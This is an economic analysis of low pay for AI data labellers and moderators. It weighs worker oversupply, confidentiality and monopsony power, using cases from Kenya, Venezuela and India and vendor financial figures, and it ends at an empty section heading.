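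Those agreements treat employee information and any information about the company's operations as confidential. The obligation lasts five years after the worker leaves, and Sama can ask a court for an order against anyone who breaks it. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that in practice workers cannot disclose their own hours, tasks or performance targets. Workers who can't discuss these things will struggle to compare jobs or organise with colleagues, and the threat of legal action may be enough to keep them quiet.

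The survey by Pidoux and colleagues suggests that such agreements are common. Of the 63 people who answered its question about problems at work, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. Most respondents had already left their jobs, and a moderators' union distributed the questionnaire, so people with grievances are probably overrepresented. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning to end the agreements. None of these sources compares the pay of workers with and without such agreements. Workers have also talked to journalists and researchers, so the secrecy is clearly incomplete.

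Workers whose experience other employers don't recognise have worse alternatives, so they will accept lower pay. Job titles and descriptions may contribute to this. One of the Teleperformance moderators was officially a "Swahili customer representative", and a Sama document describing a moderator's duties does not mention content moderation. Pidoux and colleagues say that firms sometimes describe their whole operation as "call centre services". A future employer who reads that description in a contract will see only call-centre experience.

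The two Teleperformance workers with customer service titles had salaries of 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month. The two at Sama, where some of the paperwork used the title "Content Moderator", got 60,000 including an allowance. The difference is consistent with accurate job titles raising pay, but with only four people at two companies, it could easily come from the employer. One of the two Teleperformance workers was also mostly doing call-centre work, so the customer service title was fairly accurate.

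The evidence that other employers do not credit annotation experience comes from interviews. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, cites research on annotators in India who tried to move into machine learning or data science. Employers told them they lacked the right skills and experience. Many graduates in computer science and engineering had taken annotation jobs in the hope of a career in AI, but found that they could advance only into a few management posts. Their complaint is plausible, but interviews with annotators cannot show that the employers were wrong. Annotation tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians may teach little that a machine learning engineer needs.

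According to Casilli and colleagues, clients and intermediaries also insist that the tasks are unskilled and therefore deserve little pay. Casilli and colleagues cite no evidence for this, but Sarkar gives some. The founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, compared annotators to the labourers on a Dubai skyscraper, for which "the whole credit goes to the engineer who designed it." In another study that Sarkar cites, AI developers described the health workers, farmers and others who supplied their data as "lazy" and "non-compliant". Yet even Sama's vague description of a moderator's duties asked for cultural awareness of politics and society in the relevant market, which few people outside it have.

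Pidoux and colleagues go further and say that workers' pay is unrelated to their skills. Their questionnaire covered pay, hours and problems at work but did not measure skill, so it cannot support that claim. They count mental resilience and constant availability as skills that employers fail to reward. Needing both makes the job harder, but a great many people may still be able to do it, in which case calling it skilled would not necessarily raise the wage.

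AI companies also have reasons to hide the people behind a product. According to Sarkar, customers enjoy the apparent magic, and investors want a business that can grow without hiring in proportion. Interviews give examples of this hidden work. Williams and Miceli describe workers in Madagascar who watch security footage for cameras sold as intelligent, and Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan annotator, told Koebler about a second job as the person behind AI chatbots, writing sexual messages. Williams and Miceli also cite an investment firm that found no evidence of AI at 40 per cent of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies. They take this as a sign that hidden labour is widespread, but a start-up without AI may be running ordinary software rather than relying on hidden workers.

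It is less clear how the disguise would affect wages, since the camera company still has to find people willing to watch the footage. The most likely effect is indirect. Low pay carries little risk for the company's reputation because customers who think they are buying software will not ask what the people behind it earn.

AI companies publish too little for anyone to calculate what share of a model's cost goes to labour. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though they had changed many of the questions. The index covers how much computing power, energy and water went into a model. For human data, it covers the main sources, the instructions, how and where people work, and what protections they have. It does not cover the number of workers or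 hours, so a company could earn full marks without revealing either. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani et al. (2025) found that most or all developers were opaque about data labour in each of the first two editions.

Outside estimates of the number of data workers are unreliable. Casilli told Arets, in *The myth of automation*, that there are roughly 150 million worldwide. But Casilli and colleagues cite 163 million for data workers and online freelancers combined, a group that includes designers and programmers, so the number of data workers is probably much smaller. Pidoux and colleagues list more than three million employees at a single African outsourcing firm, which is hard to believe. A union arguing for a certain share of the revenue would have no reliable headcount to start from.

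### What buyers know

The strongest reason to doubt the recognition argument is that buyers know what they are buying. They write the instructions and check the results. For a 2022 project described in *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic mainly hired American workers who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, selected the most prolific and recorded their education. Over 70 per cent had a degree. OpenAI's contract with Sama set an hourly price for labelling. In Madagascar, Casilli and colleagues found that French clients controlled the work so tightly that there were few middle-management jobs left for local people. If one developer did underrate good annotators, a competitor that saw their value could hire them away by offering a little more.

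Buyers may not know some things, such as what a price per item comes to per hour, but the argument does not depend on their ignorance. How far the wage falls below the value of the work depends on the law, the worker's alternatives and what the worker knows. In the earlier example, the worker would accept $1 for an hour that is worth $6 to the buyer. If the worker believes the buyer would never go above $1.50, an offer of $1.30 looks fair. The buyer can know the hour is worth $6 and still pay $1.30, as long as the worker does not know it.

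Confidentiality agreements keep information from workers and the public, but not from clients. The public knows what OpenAI paid Sama only because Perrigo obtained internal documents, and labellers on Remotasks did not know which company they were working for. But the work itself is well known in Nairobi. Nearly everyone Koebler spoke to during a few days in Kenya had been a data labeller or content moderator or knew one, and for years Sama had a giant sign outside its Nairobi office that read "THE SOUL OF AI". The main things workers lack are knowledge of what the client pays and a legal claim to any share of it.

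Learning that price would help only workers who could afford to refuse a low offer. If dozens of people will take the job at $1.30, a labeller who knows the work is worth $6 still can't ask for more. Casilli and colleagues also blame a massive oversupply of labour for low pay, so even in their account recognition is not the whole explanation. Journalists wrote extensively about Kenyan data workers in 2023, yet the monthly pay that men reported to WageIndicator this year is close to what the ILO's 2022 hourly figure implies. The samples differ, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Williams and Miceli's 2023 conclusion that visibility "is certainly not enough".

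## The case that a surplus of workers holds pay down

If a surplus of workers keeps pay low, then pay depends on the lowest rate that will attract as many workers as buyers need, and the value of the work hardly matters. Having many more willing workers than jobs is enough to cause this, even without secrecy or an unusually powerful buyer.

### How pay can ignore the value of the work

Suppose several buyers have 100 labelling jobs between them and 300 people could do the work equally well. The lowest hourly wage each person would accept varies evenly from $0.80 to $3.80, so each extra ten cents attracts another ten people. At $1.50, only 70 people want the jobs, so buyers with vacancies have to offer more. At $2.50, 170 people want them, so buyers can offer less. The wage settles at about $1.80, where 100 people want to work.

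Suppose the buyers find a better use for the labels, and an hour of labelling becomes worth $12 to them instead of $6. If they still need 100 people, the wage stays at $1.80, because 100 people will still work for that. The gain goes to the buyers, or to their customers if competition forces prices down. A change in the number of workers has a much larger effect on the wage. With 600 people spread over the same range, each extra ten cents attracts twenty more of them, and the wage that fills 100 jobs drops to $1.30.

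Most workers in the example earn more than their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept. Someone who would have worked for $0.80 an hour earns a dollar more than that, and only the hundredth worker earns exactly their minimum. Many workers can therefore be glad of a job that pays far less than their work is worth to the buyer.

The result depends on the number of jobs staying at 100. If the higher value led buyers to want 200 people, the wage would rise to $2.80. Economists would normally expect demand to grow like this, because a buyer who pays $1.80 for an hour worth $6 gains by buying more hours until the next one is worth only what it costs. At that point the wage equals the marginal revenue product, and the work is not underpriced by that standard. A surplus of workers can leave pay well below value only if something other than price limits how much work buyers want. For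 instance, a carmaker with a fixed amount of driving footage may gain nothing from labelling all of it a fifth time.

### Queues instead of pay cuts

Workers on task platforms usually don't bid against each other, so a surplus lowers the posted price only if buyers notice that their tasks are taken within seconds and try paying less. Platforms may also limit how low prices go. In MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), the chief technology officer of Appen, a large Australian data supplier, says the company adjusts its pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lives.

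If the posted price stays above the level that would clear the market, the surplus of workers leaves them waiting for tasks part of the time. If the buyers in the example post $2.50 an hour and everyone online gets an equal share of the tasks, about 123 people will find it worth logging on. Each has work for 81 per cent of the time, so their effective hourly pay is about $2.03. If more people joined, effective pay would fall below what the newcomers would accept. Raising the posted price by 70 cents, from $1.80 to $2.50, therefore raises effective pay by only 23 cents. The loss from waiting is smaller for people who can do something useful in the meantime. Doubling the number of potential workers to 600 would cut effective pay to $1.59 at the same posted price.

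This may be closer to how platforms work than a simple fall in wages. It would fit the ILO's 2017 survey, in which most respondents reported a shortage of tasks. *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), a World Bank study of online gig work, also reports that many people spend long hours looking for tasks without finding any.

### How many people are waiting

*How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) is the most cited count of online workers. It lists 351 platforms, gives the number of registered workers for 162 of them, and estimates the rest with a machine learning model trained mostly on web traffic. The total was 163 million profiles, of which about 19 million had ever obtained work and 5 million had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000.

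The study covers translators, designers and programmers as well as data workers, and its estimate of the share of profiles with any work is based on only seven platforms. Kässi and colleagues also adjusted for people who use several platforms, which reduces the 19 million to about 10 million. They then adjusted for people who share one account, which should raise the figure to over 12 million, but they report 8.5 million, apparently because they divided where they meant to multiply.

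Datta and Chen's estimate of 154 million to 435 million likewise covers all online gig work. The lower figure comes from website data. The upper one comes from a web survey in 17 countries and includes people who do this work only occasionally, while 132.5 million do it as a main activity. Casilli (2023) notes in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the range combines freelancing with small tasks. Neither study estimates the number of data workers.

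Comparing the number of people registered with the number hired gives a better idea of the surplus. Irwin (2017) reported on an analysis of one of the largest platforms by researchers at Oxford and Pretoria. Of the 220,000 Filipinos looking for work there, just 33,000, or 15 per cent, had ever been hired. In Kenya, 20,000 people had registered and never worked. Graham (2017), one of the researchers, argues in *Labour oversupply in the platform economy* that the oversupply makes it harder for workers to get better wages.

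These ratios probably exaggerate the surplus. Registering is easy, and an unused profile may belong to somebody who found another job years ago or never seriously looked for tasks. It is also unclear whether the surplus has been growing. Registrations more than tripled in about five years, from 50 million in 2015, according to an earlier study. But the share who had ever found work was 10 per cent then and about 12 per cent in 2020, which suggests that the number of people getting some work grew at least as fast. For data work specifically, Casilli and colleagues report that Clickworker went from 2 million registered workers around the start of the pandemic to 4.5 million by the time they wrote, but they do not say how many were active.

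A shortage of good local jobs brings many of these people into data work, including several whom the news site Context interviewed in 2023. Dinesh Raj, an engineering graduate in the Indian city of Salem, could not find a well-paid job and worked nights on Mechanical Turk, where buyers might approve only two of every ten tasks. Anu K, who has a master's degree, had few options in her small town in Kerala and was happy to earn about $220 a month at the labelling company Infolks. So few local employers wanted their degrees that having one did little to raise the pay they would accept.

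### Venezuela

Venezuela is the clearest example of a sudden increase in the supply of workers. Under Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, the country used its oil income to expand education and distribute computers to young people. The fall in oil prices in the mid-2010s, together with political instability and sanctions, caused an economic collapse. Inflation was still 600 per cent in 2021, according to Tubaro and colleagues, and about nine in ten people were poor. Many well-educated Venezuelans had computers and internet connections but no job that paid enough to live on.

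Demand for labelling was rising just as Venezuela's economy collapsed. MIT Technology Review reports that Volkswagen, BMW and other carmakers began spending billions on self-driving cars because they feared losing out to Tesla and Uber. From 2017 they wanted labels that were at least 99 per cent accurate, and specialised platforms emerged to supply them. These platforms paid in dollars, while wages in bolívars lost value daily.

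*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) found that Venezuelan data workers made $15 to $60 a week, and about $20 on average, when the minimum wage was around $1 a month. An average week of data work therefore paid about as much as 20 months at the minimum wage. But the minimum wage had become almost meaningless, so this comparison makes the platforms' pay look better than it was. Data workers' monthly income was low compared with the average Venezuelan wage.

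By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up about 75 per cent of the workforce on each. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) compares two rounds of a survey on another platform, CrowdFlower. Between the rounds, the share of Venezuelan respondents who relied on CrowdFlower as their main source of income rose from 29 to 41.5 per cent, while in most other countries the share hardly changed.

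In the earlier example, a crisis like this adds workers with lower reservation wages. Suppose 100 people join the original 300, with reservation wages spread evenly from $0.30 to $1.30. The wage falls from $1.80 to $1.05, a bigger drop than doubling the original workforce caused. The newcomers take 75 of the 100 jobs, and most of the original workers leave because the pay is no longer worth their time.

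Changes in Venezuelans' incomes mostly fit the queue version of this explanation. Oskarina Fuentes, who trained as an oil and gas engineer, moved from Venezuela to Colombia in 2019 and worked full time on Appen, where she averaged $70 a week. Tasks had been available around the clock, but they became scarce and arrived at odd hours as more people joined. By 2022 she made only $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. In a good week she could make $300 in a few hours if she claimed the task within seconds of its appearance.

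Newer workers did worse. Appen sorted accounts into four levels, and workers had to complete tasks at the bottom two before they could do the better jobs. Once the beginners' tasks had nearly run out, new workers had almost no way to move up except to buy an established account on the black market, which they could lose if Appen found out.

Venezuelans who solve captchas for a living earn 50 cents to $1.50 per thousand, according to *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a case study of data work on three continents. At ten seconds per captcha, that is 18 to 54 cents an hour.

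Scale AI cut pay directly on its platform Remotasks. It recruited heavily in Venezuela from 2019, and in early 2020 it started an invitation-only programme there with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. A few months later it stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. It reduced the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April. A Scale executive told MIT Technology Review that Venezuelans averaged slightly more than 90 cents an hour on the platform.

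Oversupply was probably not the only cause of falling incomes. Uber bought the company behind Spare5 in 2019 and restricted access to the platform, so one source of work shrank while people were still joining the others. The pandemic then brought in more workers while clients were cutting their budgets. The evidence for the decline comes mainly from interviews, and nobody seems to have published piece rates over time. Having plenty of applicants let Scale cut pay on Remotasks without running out of workers, but it doesn't explain why Scale chose to do so.

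The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela*, published this year, reports that few tasks now reach the country. Fuentes is still in Medellín. When AFP (2025) interviewed her, she was working for five platforms and earning between 5 and 25 cents a task.

### Moving the work to cheaper places

Buyers and vendors can find cheaper workers without a crisis by moving the work to other countries. Scale first recruited in the Philippines and Kenya, then in Venezuela, and by 2022 it had run online training camps in Asia, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabic-speaking countries. By then, Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was falling. Workers in North Africa told MIT Technology Review that Scale had cut their pay by more than a third within months. The company said it had brought the project's rates into line with those of similar projects.

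Labour costs are a key reason for such moves, according to the introduction to *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* (2026), a book on platform work. Vendors also look for cheaper places within a country. Muzammil Hussain, the founder of the Indian labelling firm Tika Data, told Context that clients do not pay much for simple work, so he set up in small towns and villages to cut costs. His workers earned $183 to $305 a month, which he called a very good salary in a village.

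Each new location adds to the pool of people who will accept low pay, and the possibility that work will move there may be enough to discourage workers elsewhere from asking for more. But language, time zones and sanctions restrict where tasks can go, and clients sometimes exclude Venezuelans because they expect poor work from them. Tubaro and colleagues found that some Venezuelans disguise their location to get tasks reserved for people in neighbouring countries, believing that those tasks pay better. This suggests that accepting low pay is not enough to attract every client.

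### Vendors that undercut each other

Competition among vendors is separate from competition among workers. Silva (2026), in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon appears to use 18 data suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A single client can provide up to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, so losing a contract to a cheaper rival can be disastrous.

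How much of this price pressure reaches workers depends on what the vendor pays them. A vendor that already pays the lowest wage that will fill its jobs can't cut pay further without losing staff, so it has to absorb a lower contract price through smaller profits or harder quotas. A vendor that pays more than it needs to can cut wages, so underbidding is most dangerous for companies that try to pay well.

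During the pandemic, clients had less to spend and the market had more workers, and MIT Technology Review reports that even some vendors that advertised themselves as ethical lowered wages and lengthened hours. One employee in Kenya, at a firm with a reputation for good practice, could no longer support her child on her salary and took a second job on Remotasks that started at 3 a.m.

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes how Tattle, an Indian non-commercial group that builds datasets about online abuse, won funding from the industry consortium ML Commons for 2,000 Hindi prompts that test how safely chatbots respond to hate and sexual violence. Tattle paid its 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, 1,200 rupees ($13.50) an hour, about ten times the usual Indian rate for data work.

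ML Commons accepted the proposal only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that a larger dataset made this way would be considered too expensive. The pilot had six 90-minute workshops, and Tattle later shared out leftover money as a bonus. Even if every contributor attended them all, their pay came to only about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt. At that rate, two million prompts would cost over $4 million, and a vendor paying a tenth as much could save the buyer most of that.

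Tattle itself reached the conclusion about cost, and Chandhiramowuli, the lead author, was helping the group with its work at the time. Tattle's contributors were also specialists, so the usual rate for labelling may be the wrong comparison. Still, a data worker who had recently founded her own firm told Chandhiramowuli that new companies quote very low rates to undercut their competitors.

Google's break with Appen is often described in similar terms. In 2023, Appen's American workers on a Google project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after a union-backed campaign. The following year, Google ended the contract and moved the work to new suppliers, saying it wanted to be more efficient. Google had provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Silva presents the pay rise and the cancellation together, but the timing alone can't show that one caused the other.

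### Why growing demand has not ended the surplus

Demand for AI data has boomed, but this raises pay only if demand grows faster than the supply of workers. In the example, 200 jobs instead of 100 would raise the wage from $1.80 to $2.80. If the number of workers also doubled, the wage would stay at $1.80.

Supply can grow quickly because routine tasks take little training and anyone with a phone or laptop can register. Fast Company, summarising the World Bank study, reports that demand for online gig work rose 41 per cent between 2016 and early 2023. Registrations more than tripled between 2015 and 2020. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different years and many kinds of work, and the number of registrations isn't the number of workers. Most of the data also predates the rush to build chatbots.

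Some annotators did benefit from growing demand. John Anthony Abayari, an annotator in the Philippines, told Context that his pay rose from $218 a month in 2019 to about $720 as a freelance video annotator by early 2023, though he found the market highly competitive. Experienced annotators may be competing with far fewer people than the registration figures suggest.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that companies have since been cutting back on simple tasks, because AI increasingly produces its own training data, and moving towards more specialised evaluation. Automation had already reduced the labour needed for each label. For some jobs, Scale runs the client's data through its own models first, then pays people to correct the mistakes. Spending on data can therefore grow while labellers in Nairobi or Caracas get fewer hours of work.

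Market growth doesn't protect the workers at any one vendor either. Google, which had reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, cut ties with Scale in June 2025 after Meta announced it would buy 49 per cent of the company. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors.

There may be a surplus of workers for more specialised work too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people now doing higher-paid AI training work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Few labellers qualify for these jobs, but growing numbers of the people who do are also looking for work.

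AI may also add to the supply of routine workers. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to replace tasks in the two countries' outsourcing industries, which employ millions of people. Many of them speak English and are used to doing computer work for foreign clients. If they lose their jobs, some will probably turn to data work, with fewer alternatives than before.

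## The case that buyers and intermediaries hold pay below the work's value

Economists who blame buyers for low pay point out that a company can often cut pay and keep most of its workers. This is called monopsony power. Although the word literally means a single buyer, a company with many rivals can have this power if its workers don't know about the other jobs, don't like them or can't easily switch.

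### How monopsony power lowers pay

The usual measure of a buyer's power over pay is the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in workers available to a buyer when it changes pay by one per cent. If the elasticity is 2, a buyer that cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its workers. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because all workers leave for a rival after even the smallest cut.

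The 300 potential labellers in the earlier example have reservation wages from $0.80 to $3.80 an hour. If there is only one buyer and it offers $1.80, 100 of them will want the job. To get 110, the buyer has to offer $1.90, and because it pays everyone the same rate, it must also give the first 100 a ten-cent raise. The ten newcomers cost $19 an hour and the raises cost $10, so each newcomer earns $1.90 but adds $2.90 to the buyer's hourly costs. The buyer therefore stops hiring while an extra hour of work is still worth much more than the wage.

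In general, a buyer facing elasticity e has to raise pay by 1/e per cent to get one per cent more workers. An extra hour therefore costs the wage plus the wage divided by e. The buyer makes the most profit by hiring until that cost equals the marginal revenue product, which gives:

pay = marginal revenue product × e ÷ (1 + e)

Workers get 83 per cent of what they add to revenue when the elasticity is 5, 67 per cent when it is 2, and 9 per cent when it is 0.1. The markdown is the remaining share. If every hour of labelling in the example brings in $6, the sole buyer hires 260 people at $3.40 an hour. The elasticity at that wage is about 1.3, and workers get 57 per cent of the $6. Several buyers competing freely for the same people would bid the wage up to $6.

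### The Mechanical Turk estimates

The best-known estimates for task work come from *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018). They collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks buyers posted on Mechanical Turk between 2014 and 2017, and measured how long each batch stayed up before workers had taken all of it. If workers readily move to better-paid tasks, better-paid batches should run out much sooner.

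In the raw data, better-paid batches stayed up longer, probably because buyers pay more for tasks that are long or dull. Dube and colleagues therefore trained a machine learning model to predict both the pay and the duration of a batch from its description, size, time limit and other details. Batches that paid more than predicted did go faster than predicted, but only slightly. An increase of 10 per cent in pay shortened the wait by about 0.8 per cent, an elasticity of 0.08. Estimates for separate periods ranged from 0.04 to 0.17.

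The team's software checked the site only every 10 or 30 minutes, so it could miss batches that workers took between checks. If those were often the better-paid ones, workers were more responsive to pay than the estimate suggests.

Dube and colleagues also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Two of them offered people who had just finished a simple task more of the same work at a randomly chosen rate. One offered 10 to 25 cents for transcribing text and found an elasticity of about 0.23. The other offered 5 to 15 cents for marking up pages of the 1850 census of enslaved people in the United States and found an elasticity of about 0.05. Even people who spent more than ten hours on the platform and worked mainly for the money hardly responded to pay, with elasticities of about 0.2 and 0.1 in the two experiments.

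The other three experiments recreated an ordinary search for work. The researchers posted a generic task, asked people whether they wanted to hear about future jobs, and then showed each volunteer a follow-up task at only one price. In one experiment, 1,800 people each saw an offer of 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review. Of the 600 in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. The three experiments together gave an elasticity of 0.06, and the weighted average for all five was 0.14.

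Another of these experiments asked people to think of uses for a brick. Fifty-two per cent accepted for no pay, 58 per cent for 5 cents and 69 per cent for 25 cents. Agreeing to do a quick task for nothing is unlike choosing a job, so it is hard to infer from these results how many labellers would quit if their hourly rate fell.

Dube and colleagues use a version of the formula above to calculate from their elasticities that workers received less than 20 per cent of their productivity. They did not measure productivity directly, and the figure holds only if buyers set pay to maximise profit. Some may not have, since at least one research funder had set a minimum rate for crowdworkers paid from its grants.

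The data are also old, and Amazon has since set 30 September 2026 as the platform's last day, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Most of the data come from workers in the United States, and an American with another income can ignore a difference of a few cents. We can't tell from these estimates whether a Venezuelan who lives on such tasks would chase the better-paid ones harder or take anything that appears.

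### From elasticity to markdown

An elasticity of 0.1 is extremely low compared with other labour markets. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reviews 73 studies and reports a median elasticity of 1.9, which would put pay at about 66 per cent of the marginal revenue product. The middle half of the estimates runs from 1.2 to 3.7, or pay of 55 to 79 per cent. Dube and Naidu also worked on the Mechanical Turk paper.

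The difference may partly reflect time, because leaving a job takes longer than declining a task and experiments usually last days or weeks. A worker who accepts a badly paid batch today may still move to another platform over the next six months. In one study that Caldwell and colleagues describe, the long-run elasticity was more than three times the short-run one. But even tripling the Mechanical Turk figure to 0.3 would imply that workers are paid only 23 per cent of the value of what they produce.

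Caldwell and colleagues mainly warn that the elasticity measures how much power a buyer has, while the markdown also depends on how the buyer uses that power. The formula linking the two works only if attracting workers is the buyer's sole concern and pay is its only tool, but a buyer of labels also cares who does the labelling.

Suppose that half of a vendor's annotators are careful and produce labels worth $10 an hour, while the other half are careless and produce $2 worth. The careful ones have better alternatives, so their elasticity is 3, against 1 for the rest. The average value is $6 an hour and the average elasticity is 2, so the formula gives a wage of $4. But a vendor that has to pay everyone the same rate would choose $5.33, because a lower rate would drive away mostly the careful annotators. Using the average elasticity would therefore suggest that workers are paid a third less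 than their work is worth on average, when the gap is only a ninth.

The pay rate may also leave out the value workers place on flexibility. Scale AI answered recent criticism by pointing out that contributors choose when and how much they work. If workers value that freedom, a company with monopsony power can offer it in place of some pay, and the markdown then applies to pay and flexibility together. This argument is fair for someone with a full-time job who labels images in the evening, but much weaker for the woman in Caracas who has to log on at 4 a.m. to find any tasks.

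### Where the buyers' power could come from

On Mechanical Turk, a tenth of the buyers posted over 98 per cent of the tasks. But Dube and colleagues doubt that this concentration was the main source of buyers' power over pay, since workers could see everyone's tasks in one place. They put more weight on workers' differing tastes and on how hard it was to find the best offer. Tasks varied in how long and enjoyable they were and how reliably the buyer approved the work, and workers could not sort them by real hourly pay.

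Workers respond more to pay when they have a close alternative. Caldwell and colleagues describe experiments with Uber drivers in which those who could also drive for its competitor Lyft responded much more strongly to what Uber paid. Several features of the data work industry make it harder for workers to move to another platform, which should make them less responsive to pay.

Platforms' rating systems may help buyers hold pay down. Mechanical Turk let buyers restrict a task to workers whose past work had a high approval rate, so a rejection could also cost a worker access to later tasks. The site had no equivalent rating for buyers, and workers had to build outside tools such as Turkopticon to warn each other about bad ones. A good record also counts for little on other platforms. A worker at the top of Appen's four levels would have to start again elsewhere, and would lose that progress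 if Appen closed the account. Such a worker might accept a pay cut that newcomers would refuse, though no experiment seems to have measured this.

Missed payments can also push pay below the stated rate. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to check 40 posts an hour, at about 10 cents each. The rate for a successfully completed hour was $3.50, well above the Brazilian average of less than $2, but in many cases the payment never came. If half the hours went unpaid, the real rate would be $1.75. GIZ notes that many data workers have no written terms of employment, which makes a missing payment hard to dispute.

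Workers often can't compare buyers because vendors give projects nicknames and workers don't know who the buyer is. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" on the platform of Telus, a Canadian vendor. It paid Egyptians $50 for videos imitating security camera footage, and Dias never learned who had ordered it. Workers who don't know the client can't look for another vendor that pays more for the same client's work. Asking around is also risky at Appen, whose terms tell workers not to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups.

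Large clients have power over vendors too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data work companies, and Silva found that they avoid depending on any one vendor so they can shop around. Clients may also own the tools. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* recalls that Sama's staff did Meta's work entirely in Meta's software and apps. A client that owns the software, instructions and data can move a project to another vendor fairly easily, which makes it hard for the vendor to insist on a higher price.

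Markdowns at successive stages multiply. If a client pays a vendor two-thirds of what an hour of labelling is worth, and the vendor passes on two-thirds of that, the worker gets 44 per cent of the hour's value before any overheads are deducted. A supply elasticity of 2 at each stage, close to the median in Caldwell and colleagues' review, would produce markdowns of this size.

Platforms also have to retain both buyers and workers. Dube and colleagues suggest that if buyers are quicker to leave, a platform's owner does best by letting them keep most of the gains, which would explain why Amazon did so little to help workers find better-paid tasks. Amazon also sells data work through its cloud services, where customers can hire annotators from recommended vendors. According to Tech Policy Press, such services do not appear to check those vendors' working conditions.

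### Where the client's money goes

OpenAI's contract with Sama is the clearest case where both the client's price and the worker's wage are known for the same hour of work. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which junior labellers received $1.32 to $1.44. Sama attributed the gap to its other costs.

Supervisors' wages account for little of the gap. A hypothetical team might have ten labellers taking home $1.40 an hour, two analysts on $2 and a leader on $3.74, the highest figure Sama gave for the project. Together they would take home $21.74 an hour, or $2.17 for each hour of labelling. If OpenAI paid only for labellers' time, that would leave over $10 of the $12.50 for taxes, benefits, counselling, offices, sales staff, management in San Francisco and profit.

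The size of the markdown depends almost entirely on how much of that remainder was genuine cost. If overheads and taxes came to $5 an hour, the labeller's hour was worth $7.50 to Sama, and the $1.40 wage was 19 per cent of that. If they came to $10, the wage was 56 per cent of the hour's value, and if they came to $11, it was 93 per cent and there was hardly any markdown. Sama gave no breakdown. The project was also small and short, so its setup costs would have been spread over few hours. OpenAI told Perrigo that the contracts came to about $150,000, rather than the $200,000 first agreed, and that it had set no productivity targets.

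Published accounts for larger vendors are more informative. Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of $230.8 million, and Quartr's *Appen (APX) H2 2025 earnings summary* gives a gross margin of 40.3 per cent. Appen (2026) defines gross margin as revenue minus crowd expenses, so the crowd received nearly 60 per cent of revenue. The figures in Appen's newer *H1 FY26 results* (2026) and in the 2025 accounts of Innodata, an American data company, look similar.

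| | Revenue | Spent directly on the work | Left after other operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appen, 2025 | $230.8m | 60% | 5% |
| Appen, first half of 2026 | $119.9m | 63% | 4% |
| Innodata, 2025 | $251.7m | 60% | 16% |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614m | 60–70% | not public |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Appen's direct spending is what it pays its crowd, while Innodata's includes all direct operating costs, some of which are not wages. Appen's figures for what is left exclude depreciation and several one-off items. Mercor's revenue figure comes from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and its payout share is Sacra's estimate. That share implies that contractors received $368 million to $430 million in six months, which is consistent with Sacra's report of daily payouts over $2 million. About 91 per cent of Mercor's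 revenue came from companies that build AI models, so it depends heavily on a few clients.

Giving crowd workers all of Appen's 2025 operating surplus of $12.2 million would have raised their pay by only about 9 per cent. After depreciation and other costs, the company made an underlying loss of $10.3 million. It spends the other 35 per cent of its revenue on staff, software, sales and other costs, and cutting these could free more money for raises. Appen says AI will help it cut about $12 million a year from the costs of its business outside China, but it has no obligation to pass any of the savings on to workers.

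These shares are several times higher than the 11 to 16 per cent that labellers on the OpenAI project took home. Part of the difference is that Appen's contractors, like Mercor's, pay their own taxes and working costs. The averages also include workers in every country. China alone brought in 64 per cent of Appen's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the accounts do not show what a contractor in Kenya received for each dollar a client spent.

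Appen told Silva's organisation, the Dutch research centre SOMO, that it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offered workers counselling. That may be true, but it does not explain how Appen divides the client's money between itself and its workers.

If the vendors' margins are this thin, most of any large markdown must go to the clients through low prices. The vendors' accounts can't confirm this because they show the price of the data but not its value to the buyer.

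### Can there be both a queue and a markdown?

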